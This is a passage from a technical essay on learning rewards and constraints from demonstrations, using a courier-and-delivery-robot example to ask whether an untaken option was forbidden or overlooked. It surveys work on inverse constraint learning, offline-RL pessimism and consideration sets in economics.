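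A perfectly rational courier would never skip an open shortcut they had weighed, so with unlimited rationality the robot in the last row has seen a choice to which it assigned zero probability. The analysis by Jonnavittula and Losey leaves out such cases. But the effect also occurs without a contradiction. Suppose an open shortcut is worth only 4, so that the main road is always the best choice. With β = 1, adding the lane lowers the robot's confidence from 58% to 50%. With unlimited rationality, its confidence is 50% throughout.

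So with limited rationality, extra options can reduce confidence, but they don't always. Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated users who made mistakes, and the robots with large sets of options were still overconfident. The kind of option added probably explains the difference. In the grids, every path was the best one under some possible reward function, so an added path, like the lane, could count against whatever the robot had come to believe. For the users with handicaps, most of the added movements would have served their real aims better, like an open courtyard.

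The advice also differs because Freedman and colleagues average over random sets, while Jonnavittula and Losey consider the worst set that could occur. Freedman and colleagues favour a large set because it makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the disastrous class B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey prefer a robot that learns nothing to one that is certain of something false.

Both recommendations guard against the disastrous case where the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. A large set includes nearly every option, so it contains bad ones as well as good. A small set of clumsy imitations works by including options worse than the demonstration and leaving out better ones that the person may have missed.

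In the grid results, a large set has no advantage when the person has overlooked the best option. Adding options then puts the robot in B2, where mean regret is 0.23, while a set containing only options the person weighed puts it in A1, where mean regret is 0.04. The comparison is rough because the runs in the two classes used different random sets, but it suggests that the danger of a small set comes from filling it with the wrong options.

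In the courier example, assuming the small set leaves the robot's belief about the courtyard unchanged. Let p be its initial probability that the courtyard is forbidden. Crossing is then worth 8 − 20p on average, which is more than the main road's 5 only if p is below 15%. Above that level, the robot stays on the main road whichever set it assumes. But if it assumes the large set, it is practically certain that the courtyard is forbidden and has no reason to ask, whereas with the small set it recognizes that it is still uncertain.

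When p starts below 15%, the small set can be the more dangerous assumption. Suppose p starts at 10% and the courier has considered the courtyard but stayed out because it is closed. The trips are then strong evidence of the ban, but a robot with the small set ignores it and drives through, losing 17 points each time. Jonnavittula and Losey call their method risk-averse, meaning that the robot remains uncertain, but an uncertain robot can still act recklessly if it starts out too optimistic.

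A large set is therefore the better assumption when the expert has probably examined the alternatives, or when avoiding a good option does little harm and using a forbidden one does a lot. A small set is better when people plainly couldn't do what they wanted, as long as the robot asks or takes care when it is unsure. The robot can also give each possible set a probability instead of choosing one. The earlier 71% estimate that the courtyard was forbidden came from such a calculation, in which couriers overlooked 40% of allowed shortcuts.

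### Could not, or did not think of it

The mathematics is the same whether the courier's van was too tall for the archway or the courier never thought of the courtyard, because in both cases the courtyard is missing from the set of options the courier chose from. But a robot that discovers that the courtyard is missing should respond differently in the two cases.

If the expert could not do something, the robot can try to improve on the demonstration. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied experts whose controls limited them, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along only a few axes at a time. Their robot ignores which actions the expert took and learns to score how close each situation is to the goal, with later situations in a demonstration scoring higher. When the robot explores a path that no expert took, it looks for familiar situations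 at both ends and fills in the scores between them. It earns reward for any movement that brings it closer to the goal. A real arm trained this way finished a task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for an arm that imitated the expert.

The same method would probably send the delivery robot through the courtyard. The route leaves one familiar street and joins another nearer the destination, so the robot would score everything in between as progress. That is fine if the courier avoided the courtyard only because the van was too tall, but not if the hospital has banned traffic there. Li and colleagues include safety constraints among the things that may limit an expert. Some of these constraints protect only the expert or the equipment, but others should apply to the robot too.

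If the person failed to consider something, the obvious response is to point it out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies aspects of the task that the first demonstrations reveal little about, and asks the person to pay attention to them in a second round. It interprets the second round differently from the first, assuming that the person chose carefully about the aspects it had mentioned and much less carefully about the rest. Pointing out the courtyard wouldn't help a courier whose van was too tall to use it, and a better joystick wouldn't help someone who had never thought of a movement.

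An observer can sometimes detect what one agent can't do by watching another. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies pairs of agents that carry an object together. If one of them can't make a certain movement, the other has to compensate to keep the object on course, and an observer can infer the first one's limitation from this. The courier drives alone, so the forty trips contain no such clue.

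### What later research has added

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about human behaviour still let a learner with unlimited data infer a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. A learner that assumes experts are perfectly optimal can't tolerate any error in that assumption, but one that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational can tolerate a great deal, as long as the real expert takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often.

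An overlooked option always breaks the first part of that condition, because the expert never takes it. Skalse and Abate expect this to matter little, since most algorithms would treat the action as merely very rare. The failure is serious when the expert overlooks the best action and so doesn't take it most often. This matches the division between the A and B classes in the grids.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only what is best in the original environment. Suppose the courier overlooks a back street worth 4. The robot will still correctly prefer the main road, but it will rank the back street far too low, which will matter when roadworks close the main road. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational experts is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if everything it assumes, except possibly β, is correct.

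Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even mild errors about how actions change the world can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Overlooking an expert's inability to do something can be an error of this kind. For example, a robot that believes a courier's van can pass under an archway, when the van is too tall, is wrong about what would happen if the courier turned towards it.

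Some evidence suggests that a learner doesn't need an exact account of people's limitations. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann rationality by default badly hurt learning when simulated people deviated from rationality in other ways. But a learner that knew the right type of deviation, such as short-sighted planning, often did much better, even if it was wrong about the details. If the same is true of overlooked options, a robot could benefit from knowing that couriers overlook shortcuts without knowing exactly which ones.

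Losey's group has continued to compare people's behaviour with nearby alternatives. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score a person's movement above slightly altered versions of it. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) instead treat nearby actions as things a clumsy teacher may have *meant* to do. Designers can let the robot depart further from what it saw when the teacher is a novice than when the teacher is an expert. These methods deal with unsteady movements better than with routes the teacher overlooked. A drive through the courtyard isn't a slightly altered drive down the main road, so a robot that considers only small changes would learn nothing about it.

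Elsewhere, it is still common to assume that the expert chose from a large set of options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a demonstration from a highly rational person as preferable to any alternative trajectory. Methods that infer constraints from what experts avoid often make a similar assumption. When the assumption is wrong, a better-fitting reward function can't always compensate. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to reproduce the behaviour of a simulated driver with limited attention.

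Showing people all the options doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they may still miss what matters about them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines the comparisons used to train chatbots, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and most people pick the better answer in every pair. B beats C by a wide margin because the difference is easy to see, but A beats B and C only narrowly because its advantages are hard to spot. The standard model assumes people pay equal attention to every pair, so a wide margin raises its estimate of an answer's value. It therefore ranks B above A, and more votes of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

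## How do current methods read actions no expert demonstrates?

A learner that infers rewards can wrongly infer that an expert who overlooked a shortcut dislikes saving time. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, also called inverse constraint learning, avoids that mistake by taking the reward function as given. The learner is given how much the courier values a fast trip and uses the demonstrations to infer which states or actions are off limits. This suits many real tasks, because people can usually say what they want done but can't list every rule they follow. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend making toast in your kitchen, who doesn't need to be told not to break the plates.

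When the learner already knows the reward, the main evidence for a constraint is a high-reward action that no expert takes. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) generated trajectories that scored better than the expert's on the known reward and treated them all as unsafe. They reasoned that the expert would have taken a better trajectory if it were safe, but this holds only if the expert had thought of it.

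### Finding the missing behaviour

Usually many different constraints could explain why an expert passed up a better trajectory. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable each would make the demonstrations. Their method has five steps:

1. Build a model of the environment that includes the known reward but none of the unknown constraints. For the courier, this is a map on which the courtyard is open and worth 8.
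2. Use the Boltzmann rule to predict how often an unconstrained expert would follow each possible trajectory.
3. List candidate constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment, and discard any that a demonstration breaks.
4. Add the remaining candidate that removes the largest share of the predicted behaviour.
5. Update the predictions and repeat, until the next constraint would barely improve the fit.

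The model predicts that about 95% of trips on the courier's map will cross the courtyard, but none of the recorded trips do. Forbidding the courtyard rules out all of those predicted trips at once, so the method selects that constraint.

In Scobee and Sastry's method, a "constraint" can be a rule or a physical limit. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because of its engine. The method would therefore draw the same conclusion whether a van avoids an archway because it is too tall or because traffic is banned there.

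### Where the certainty comes from

The strength of the conclusion follows from the Boltzmann formula. The probability of a trajectory is the exponential of its reward divided by Z, the sum of the same quantity over every trajectory the expert could take. A new constraint leaves the demonstrated trajectories and their rewards alone but removes others from the sum. If the removed trajectories made up a share p of the predicted behaviour, Z shrinks to (1 − p)Z, and each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. For N independent demonstrations:

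likelihood gain = (1 / (1 − p))^N

For the courier, p is 95.3% and N is 40, so the gain is about 21⁴⁰, or 10⁵³. Scobee and Sastry give all constraints the same prior probability, so a robot choosing between "forbidden" and "allowed" would be practically certain that the courtyard is forbidden. It would be just as certain if the courtyard were allowed and the courier had never considered it.

A small change to the model removes most of this certainty. Let q be the probability that the courier never considered the courtyard. A courier who didn't consider it takes the main road every time, so the gain becomes:

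likelihood gain = 1 / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^N)

However many trips the robot sees, this can't exceed 1/q.

| Chance that the courier overlooked the courtyard (q) | Gain after 1 trip | Gain after 40 trips | Probability of a ban after 40 trips, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual assumption) | 21 | 10⁵³ | Practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 21 | 1 million | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 99% |
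| 40% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 71% |

Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of an oversight divides the gain by 10⁴⁷, so almost all of the original certainty came from setting q to zero rather than from the trips. The bottom row reproduces the earlier estimate of 71%, which further recordings hardly change after the first few trips.

### What stops the method from forbidding everything

Forbidding any undemonstrated action makes the demonstrations at least slightly more probable. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search would therefore forbid everything the experts didn't do. They suggest three remedies: limiting the search to a library of plausible constraints, penalizing large sets of constraints, or adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the penalty as a weight multiplied by the number of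 constraints. This penalty can't separate a real ban from an overlooked shortcut, because forbidding either action improves the fit by the same amount. A library can separate them if somebody who knows the town has left courtyards out of it, but that knowledge comes from the person, not the demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry's own method stops adding constraints early. It measures the mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by 0.1 or less. A constraint that removes a share p of the predicted behaviour reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), so the threshold corresponds to a p of about 9.5%, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Forbidding the courtyard reduces the divergence by 3.05, so the method would forbid it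 after a single trip.

This rule leaves an action permitted only if the expert would seldom have wanted to take it. In a simulated grid, travellers had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and one of the real constraints prohibited moving diagonally up and to the left. The method missed that constraint because nobody going right would want to move that way. The robot might likewise fail to learn not to drive on a pavement if the pavement saves no time on the recorded trips. The mistake would be harmless until roadworks made the pavement the fastest route.

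The better an overlooked option is, the more likely current methods are to infer that it is forbidden. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, note the same pattern in a related method. They find that forbidding an unvisited state raises the likelihood most when the state lies on an optimal path, and hardly at all when it is far from any such path. A permitted shortcut that nobody has thought of lies on an optimal path, so the method is likely to treat it as forbidden.

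Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward function from people who had crossed the same space when it was empty. The method detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden. The test was favourable for inferring constraints from absence, because people had walked through that part of the room before the obstacle was there. If the courier had used the courtyard every day until last month and then stopped, the robot would have similarly good reason to suspect a new ban.

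The method can also make the opposite error and discard a real ban. It requires every demonstration to obey every constraint, so one illegal trip through the courtyard would be enough.

Later methods replace the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates how likely each state or action is to be allowed. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. Methods of this type alternate between training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to earn as much reward as the current constraints permit and adjusting the constraints to separate that policy's behaviour from the expert's. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats the states on a higher-reward trajectory as unlabelled, since only some of them may be unsafe, and tries to identify which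 ones are. The robot would then try to identify whether the archway, the yard or the exit was the problem, but would still treat at least one of them as probably forbidden.

### Learning one constraint from many tasks

An expert who performs only one task has no reason to visit most of the places that are safe. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks with different rewards but the same constraint. They describe learning as a game between policies that seek reward and a constraint that tries to expose them:

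max over c, min over π₁…π_K, max over λ₁…λ_K of Σᵢ [J(πᵢᴱ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)]

Here J(π, f) is the total amount of f that a policy π collects, πᵢᴱ is the expert's policy on task i, πᵢ is the learner's and rᵢ is the known reward. The function c assigns a cost to states and actions, and λᵢ ≥ 0 weights that cost in task i. The inner part of the game finds policies that earn as much reward as possible without incurring too much cost. The outer part chooses the cost function that penalizes those policies most compared with the experts'.

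The game is short when the courier's usual round is the only demonstration. The first cost function penalizes nothing, so the learner's policy goes through the courtyard. The courier never does, so the next cost function penalizes the courtyard. The learner's policy then returns to the main road and matches the courier's behavior, so the game ends with the courtyard penalty as its constraint.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. When the network learned from one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and then combining the ten results also failed. When the network learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered the maze approximately, because experts with different goals had walked down different corridors, and a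 single visit shows that a corridor is open.

A courier's other jobs could help in the same way. If the courier drove into the courtyard to deliver a parcel to the hospital pharmacy, a constraint that forbade all driving there would no longer fit. But the delivery would not show that the courier may cut through the courtyard on other jobs, since a hospital can admit deliveries and still ban through traffic.

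Recovering the whole constraint takes a wide variety of experts. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Each expert must also earn the most reward the constraint permits, and less than it could earn without the constraint. Even a small grid with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 such policies to meet this condition.

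They therefore guarantee instead that, on a single task with enough rounds of learning, the learner earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. With enough tasks, a similar guarantee holds on average for new tasks of the same kind. The single-task guarantee doesn't require the expert to have considered every option, or even to be optimal. But a robot that always takes the main road satisfies it, because it earns 5, as the courier does.

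The method also worked when the experts' actions contained random errors. It didn't recover the constraint exactly, but the learner outperformed those experts and was just as safe. Random errors are less troublesome than oversights because they sometimes lead an expert into safe states the expert would otherwise miss.

### When every task has the same blind spot

Demonstrations of many tasks help if an option missing from one appears in another. But suppose the courier has ten rounds that would all be faster through the courtyard, and makes 40 trips on each without ever using it. A method that assumes the courier considered every route counts these trips as 400 independent refusals, and calculates a likelihood gain of about 10⁵³⁰ from treating the courtyard as forbidden.

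If the courier had a separate 40% chance of overlooking an open courtyard on each round, the chance of overlooking it on all ten would be about 1 in 9,500. A robot that started out 50% sure of a ban should then be 99.99% sure. But if the courier either always thinks of courtyards or never does, the chance of overlooking it on all ten rounds is still 40%, and the robot should stay at 71%.

The second assumption is usually closer to the truth. If a courier doesn't think of courtyards because most are dead ends, they won't think of them on any round. Adding couriers may not help much, since people with similar experience are likely to have similar cached values. Many players of the train-yard game, for example, missed the same kind of move. More tasks fill the gaps left when an expert had no reason to go somewhere, but not those left when the expert didn't think of going there.

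Shah and colleagues studied experts with different preferences. In a small grid, one simulated expert liked walking on grass and another liked rocks, while water was off limits to both. The method had to sort 20 unlabelled trajectories by expert, learn what each expert liked and find the constraint they shared. It marked the water as forbidden, but also several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. On average over 50 runs, about 87% of the tiles it marked were forbidden. The experts calculated their policies from the whole grid, so the mistakes came only from the trajectories' limited coverage, and experts who all failed to consider the same tiles would add more.

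In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a filter that alters a robot's planned movements only when they would lead it into danger. They write that the demonstrations must cover enough of the safe states, because the method will learn to treat as forbidden any safe state that its own policy visits but the experts don't. They call the result a conservative estimate. In four simulated tests, the filter did about as well as one trained with correct safety labels. However, the experts had followed the same reference controller as the learner, so they had little reason to skip safe states that the learner would visit.

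### What newer methods ask of the expert

A kind of data *identifies* an unknown quantity if an unlimited amount of that data would determine the quantity's value. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) find that unlimited safe demonstrations identify the set of all states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the set of states that count as failure. A car travelling too fast to miss a tree is in one of these doomed states before it hits anything. A safe expert drives the same way whether the constraint forbids only the crash or the doomed states too, so no set of safe demonstrations can show which constraint the expert had in mind.

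Whether a state leads unavoidably to a forbidden one depends on the vehicle. If the lane behind the archway is too narrow for a van to turn round in, a van that enters it can't avoid the courtyard, so the learner will forbid the lane too. If the constraint learned from the van were reused, it would be needlessly strict for a small delivery robot that could turn round in the lane, and too weak for a heavier vehicle with worse brakes.

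The result also depends on the experts having considered every safe option. The main theorem relies on an expert who chooses somewhat randomly among all safe behaviour, so with unlimited data, every safe state that an unconstrained learner would reach eventually appears in the demonstrations. A state that never appears must then be unsafe. If the experts overlooked a safe courtyard, this assumption fails however much data there is, and the learner would add the courtyard to the forbidden set.

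Some recent methods still use reasoning from 2018. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot movements, simulates random inputs and keeps those that score better than the demonstration on the cost function. It treats these inputs as violations because an optimal expert would have chosen them if they were allowed.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, make a similar inference without anyone performing or recording a dangerous movement. Their method learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then makes small random changes to short stretches of the expert's behaviour and simulates the results. If a changed version would get a higher reward than the original, the method treats it as an example of what the constraint prohibits. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that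 this is correct when the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one and the predictions are exact. If the changed version were permitted, the expert could have used it to get a higher reward, so the original trajectory would not have been the best.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang, Chou and Chiu compared the forbidden area their method inferred with the true one, dividing the overlap by the total area the two covered. The average was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that had also received potentially unsafe data. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to the earlier one. They don't expect the conditions of their proof to hold exactly in practice, and these results show that the method can work without them. The results don't show how it performs when experts leave out whole routes.

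Part of the method assumes only that the expert is *locally optimal*, a weaker assumption which means that no small permitted change would improve the trajectory. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also learns from approximately locally optimal experts, and chooses which demonstrations to request next. If the courier always steers around an empty loading bay when driving straight across would be faster, local optimality suggests that something prohibits crossing it. This inference requires only that the courier considered slight changes of course, which a skilled driver probably does. A route through the courtyard isn't a slight change, so local optimality gives no reason to think it is forbidden. The assumption is easier to defend for steering than for route planning, but a network trained on what happens near the main road may still generalize badly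 to the courtyard.

Other methods infer constraints with a stated level of confidence. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) presents a method that lets the user set the level, such as 90%, and returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The method starts with a very strict constraint when it has few demonstrations and relaxes it as more arrive. It can also indicate when there are too few demonstrations to reach both the desired confidence and the desired reward.

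This confidence covers only the uncertainty from having few demonstrations by optimal experts, not the possibility that the experts overlooked something. More demonstrations by the same people wouldn't reduce that possibility. The guarantee also allows constraints that are stricter than the true ones, so the method can meet it while banning an open courtyard and losing the courier 3 points on every trip.

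*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) starts from the observation that demonstrations often don't settle what the constraint is. Its robot tracks the remaining uncertainty and plans routes with a limited chance of breaking the constraint. A robot that accepted at most a 5% risk would avoid the courtyard whether the probability of a ban was 71% or practically 100%. The difference would matter if a sign later suggested that the courtyard was open, because a robot practically certain of a ban would barely lower that probability.

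### Avoiding actions without explaining them

A robot can also learn to stay out of the courtyard without modelling why the courier does. The simplest form of imitation, *behavioural cloning*, trains a policy to give high probability to the actions experts took in each situation. Undemonstrated actions receive little probability because the probabilities must add up to one. The policy therefore avoids both forbidden and overlooked actions without representing either as harmful.

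Kim and colleagues describe a stricter approach by Lindner and colleagues, which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and limits the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. This approach does not require knowing the expert's reward, but Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only replay what experts have already done and may perform extremely badly on a new task.

Imitators aren't always safe either. In one of the mazes used by Zhang, Chou and Chiu, an imitation method called IQ-Learn broke the constraint on 0.1% of time steps but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. In another, it reached the goal from 10 and broke the constraint on 12.4% of time steps. The training data included some imperfect behaviour as well as the experts'. Small errors can also carry an imitator into situations no expert faced, where it has nothing to copy.

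Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, let the learner improve on the expert by seeking as much reward as possible while keeping its behaviour within a set distance of the expert's. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a limit of 0.1 would let the robot cross the courtyard on up to 9.5% of trips. This would gain about 0.3 points per trip on average if the courtyard were open, but lose about 1.6 if it were closed, and the robot might then meet an ambulance on any crossing. Even a small change in behaviour can greatly increase harm. For constraints that must never be broken, Papadopoulos and Vouros set the limit to zero.

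### What pessimism guarantees

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded actions and their rewards, without letting it try anything new. The records may come from experts or non-experts. The learner's value estimates for actions outside the data are little better than guesses, and some will be much too high. If it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will choose these overestimated actions.

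*Pessimism* corrects for this by marking down each estimate according to how little the data say about it. Let e(a) be the estimated reward of action a and u(a) a margin of error wide enough that the true reward r(a) lies within u(a) of the estimate. The pessimistic learner chooses the action a* with the highest value of e(a) − u(a). Then, for any alternative b:

r(a*) ≥ e(a*) − u(a*) ≥ e(b) − u(b) ≥ r(b) − 2u(b)

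The first inequality holds because the true reward can't fall below the estimate by more than the margin. The second holds because the learner preferred a* to b. The third holds because the estimate for b can't fall below its true reward by more than the same margin. Similar reasoning applies to long-run values in tasks with many steps, but the margins add up.

The learner therefore does almost as well as any alternative that the data cover thoroughly. After forty recorded trips on the main road, the robot is almost certain to earn about 5 there. It has no data on the courtyard. If all it knows is that the courtyard's value lies between minus 12 and 8, the estimate is minus 2 and the margin is 10, so the robot scores the courtyard at minus 12, its worst possible value, and stays on the main road. If the courtyard is in fact open and worth 8, the guarantee is empty, because it ensures only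 that the robot earns at least 8 − 20, or minus 12.

The robot behaves this way whether the courtyard is forbidden or overlooked. It avoids the 17-point loss but also misses the 3-point gain. Later experience will not correct this choice, because the robot never collects data about the courtyard. The planner in the train-yard study had a similar problem with moves it had rated too low to simulate.

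The guarantee also applies only to recorded rewards. Suppose the data include a careless driver who crossed the closed courtyard many times, and the recorded rewards reflect the minutes saved but not the ambulances delayed. The margin for the courtyard then shrinks around the wrong value, and the pessimistic robot drives through the courtyard.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, apply a related idea to demonstrations, although their learner also practises in the environment. The learner estimates how likely each state is to belong to the experts' behaviour. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and tries to keep the value of every action below that of an action in the closest familiar state. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove a version of this ordering for the case where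 each state is either familiar or unfamiliar, but the ordering can fail when familiarity is a matter of probability, as in their working method.

This method is meant to avoid the kind of caution that rules out a whole trajectory because of one unfamiliar step. If roadworks push the robot into a street no courier has used, a robot trained this way can still tell better moves from worse ones, and should head for the nearest familiar road. It would still rank the courtyard below the main road.

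## Can choices alone show whether an option was rejected or overlooked?

Constraint-learning methods usually assume that the courier considered crossing the courtyard and decided against it, while cautious methods avoid the courtyard whatever the courier's reason. Even a more sophisticated method can't work out the reason by observing more trips unless it already has some information about what the courier considers.

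Economists have the same difficulty interpreting shoppers' choices. Standard *revealed preference* theory infers that a person prefers x to y if they choose x when y is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that this assumes the person considered y. Someone who reads only the first page of search results may pick the best item there and miss a better one on the second page.

If a theory puts no limits on attention, any choices are consistent with any preferences. Such a theory lets us assume that the person considered only the option they chose each time. That option is then the best in a set of one, so any ranking of the options explains every choice, even the reverse of the person's real ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues credit this point to Hausman (2008).

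Choices that vary from day to day don't help either. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) study people whose attention changes at random, and note that all their choices could still be explained by their noticing only one option each time. If the courier took the main road on 70% of trips and a ring road on 30%, perhaps only one of the two came to mind on each trip, and the courier could prefer either. Both papers therefore restrict how attention can change when options are added or removed, so that some preferences can be inferred from choices.

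### Two couriers, one record

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same data. Suppose one courier considers both routes and values the courtyard at −K, where K is a large penalty. Another would value the courtyard at 8 but considers only the main road. With β = 1, their chances of taking the main road on any trip are:

courier who rejects the courtyard: 1 / (1 + e^−(K + 5))

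courier who overlooks it: 1

As the penalty K grows, the first chance approaches 1. At a penalty of 12, it falls short by one in 24 million. The robot would have to see about 17 million trips by the main road before the evidence favoured an oversight by two to one, and a slightly larger penalty would cancel that evidence. If the courier always picks the best option, or treats the ban as absolute, no number of trips can distinguish the two explanations.

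### How much the absences can prove

The robot can still calculate how likely a ban is, if it has two numbers that the trips don't supply. Let f be the probability, before it sees any trips, that the courtyard is forbidden. Let q be the probability that the courier would have considered the courtyard if it were allowed. (In the earlier table on constraint learning, q stood for the opposite, the chance of an oversight.)

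If the courtyard is forbidden, the courier never takes it, so the probability of the record is 1. If it is allowed, a courier who considers it will almost certainly use it at least once in forty trips, so the record is likely only if the courier overlooked it, which has probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(forbidden | never taken) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − q))

With f = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the answer is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. With q = 1, it is 100%, the same result that most constraint-learning methods give.

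| Chance of a ban before the trips (f) | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 100% |

Crossing is still worthwhile only if the chance of a ban is below 15%. The absences can only raise that chance, so q affects the decision only when f is below 15%. If f is 10%, the robot should cross when q is below about 37% and stay out otherwise. Its decision then depends on how observant couriers are, which it can't learn from forty trips by the main road.

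The formula has no term for how often couriers think of *forbidden* routes because that rate doesn't affect the record. Couriers stay out of a forbidden courtyard whether or not they think of it. The rate matters only if the robot gets separate evidence of an oversight, as in the earlier example.

Records of many shortcuts wouldn't supply the missing numbers either. Suppose a company has records for thousands of shortcuts, all as good as the courtyard if they are allowed, and finds that its couriers use 35% of them. Then (1 − f) × q is 0.35. It could be that 30% of the shortcuts are forbidden and couriers consider half of the rest, that none are forbidden and couriers consider 35%, or that 65% are forbidden and couriers consider all the rest. The probability that an unused shortcut is forbidden could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

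All this assumes that an oversight lasts from one trip to the next. If the courtyard had a fresh 50% chance of coming to mind on every trip, the robot could safely infer a ban from forty trips without it. But oversights that come from long experience of dead ends probably last.

### A twin who considers everything

The forty trips provide little evidence because nothing about the journey changes. Observing people's choices at many different prices might provide more, but Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that even complete knowledge of how demand responds to prices and incomes can't show whether people consider every option.

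Their result covers consumers whose consideration sets may differ but stay the same when prices change. Tastes can vary in any way from person to person, and can be related to what each person considers. The main requirement is that each option becomes more attractive when it leaves the buyer with more money. For every such consumer, Bhattacharya and Martin construct a twin who considers everything and makes the same choices:

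1. They squeeze the values of the options the consumer considers into the range between 0 and 1, without changing their order.
2. They give every other option a value between −2 and −1, which still rises a little as the option gets cheaper.
3. They let the twin choose from the whole menu. The twin always picks the consumer's choice, because every option the consumer ignores is worse than every option the consumer considers.

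Suppose the courier considers the main road, worth 5, and a ring road, worth 3, but has never thought about the courtyard. The twin has thought about the courtyard but dislikes it too much for any toll or discount to matter. The function 1 / (1 + e^−v) converts the two road values to 0.993 and 0.953. If a toll lowers the main road's value from 5 to 1, its converted value falls to 0.731, and both the courier and the twin switch to the ring road. They would make the same choices as each other at any set of prices.

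Any demand pattern that fits one model also fits the other, but some data would contradict both. For example, neither model allows an option to become more popular when its own price rises and nothing else changes.

### Why the difference may not matter for prices

The twins also lose the same amount when prices change. Economists measure such a loss by *compensating variation*, the payment that would make a person as well off as before the change. The toll leaves each of them with the ring road, worth 3, instead of the main road, worth 5, so each would need a payment worth 2 points. Neither would have used the courtyard before or after the toll, so its value doesn't affect the loss.

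Bhattacharya and Martin give a formula for the whole distribution of these payments across a population. The formula uses only the choices people would make at certain prices and incomes, and it is the same one that applies when everyone considers every option.

One of their examples is the end of US tax credits for clean vehicles. Suppose buyers can keep their present car or choose one of three new ones. One new car never had a credit, another now costs $3,750 more, and the third costs $7,500 more. An economist can find the share of buyers whom $5,000 would fully compensate without knowing which cars each buyer considered. The economist works out what people would choose if they had an extra $5,000 and the third car's price rose by only $5,000. The third car would then be exactly as affordable as it was before the change, and the other options would be as affordable as they are after the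 change with the payment included. Anyone who picks the third car would prefer the old deal on it to the new prices plus $5,000, so the payment is too small for them. It is enough for everyone else.

This works only if price changes don't affect what people consider. Online shoppers who filter out everything above a certain price violate this assumption. For cases where higher prices can shrink consideration sets but not expand them, Bhattacharya and Martin derive upper and lower bounds. If at most 10% of the car buyers stop considering an option, at least 90% still need no more than $7,500. But the average loss has no upper limit, because the few who stop considering a car may have valued it enormously.

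### When the learner can use what the expert missed

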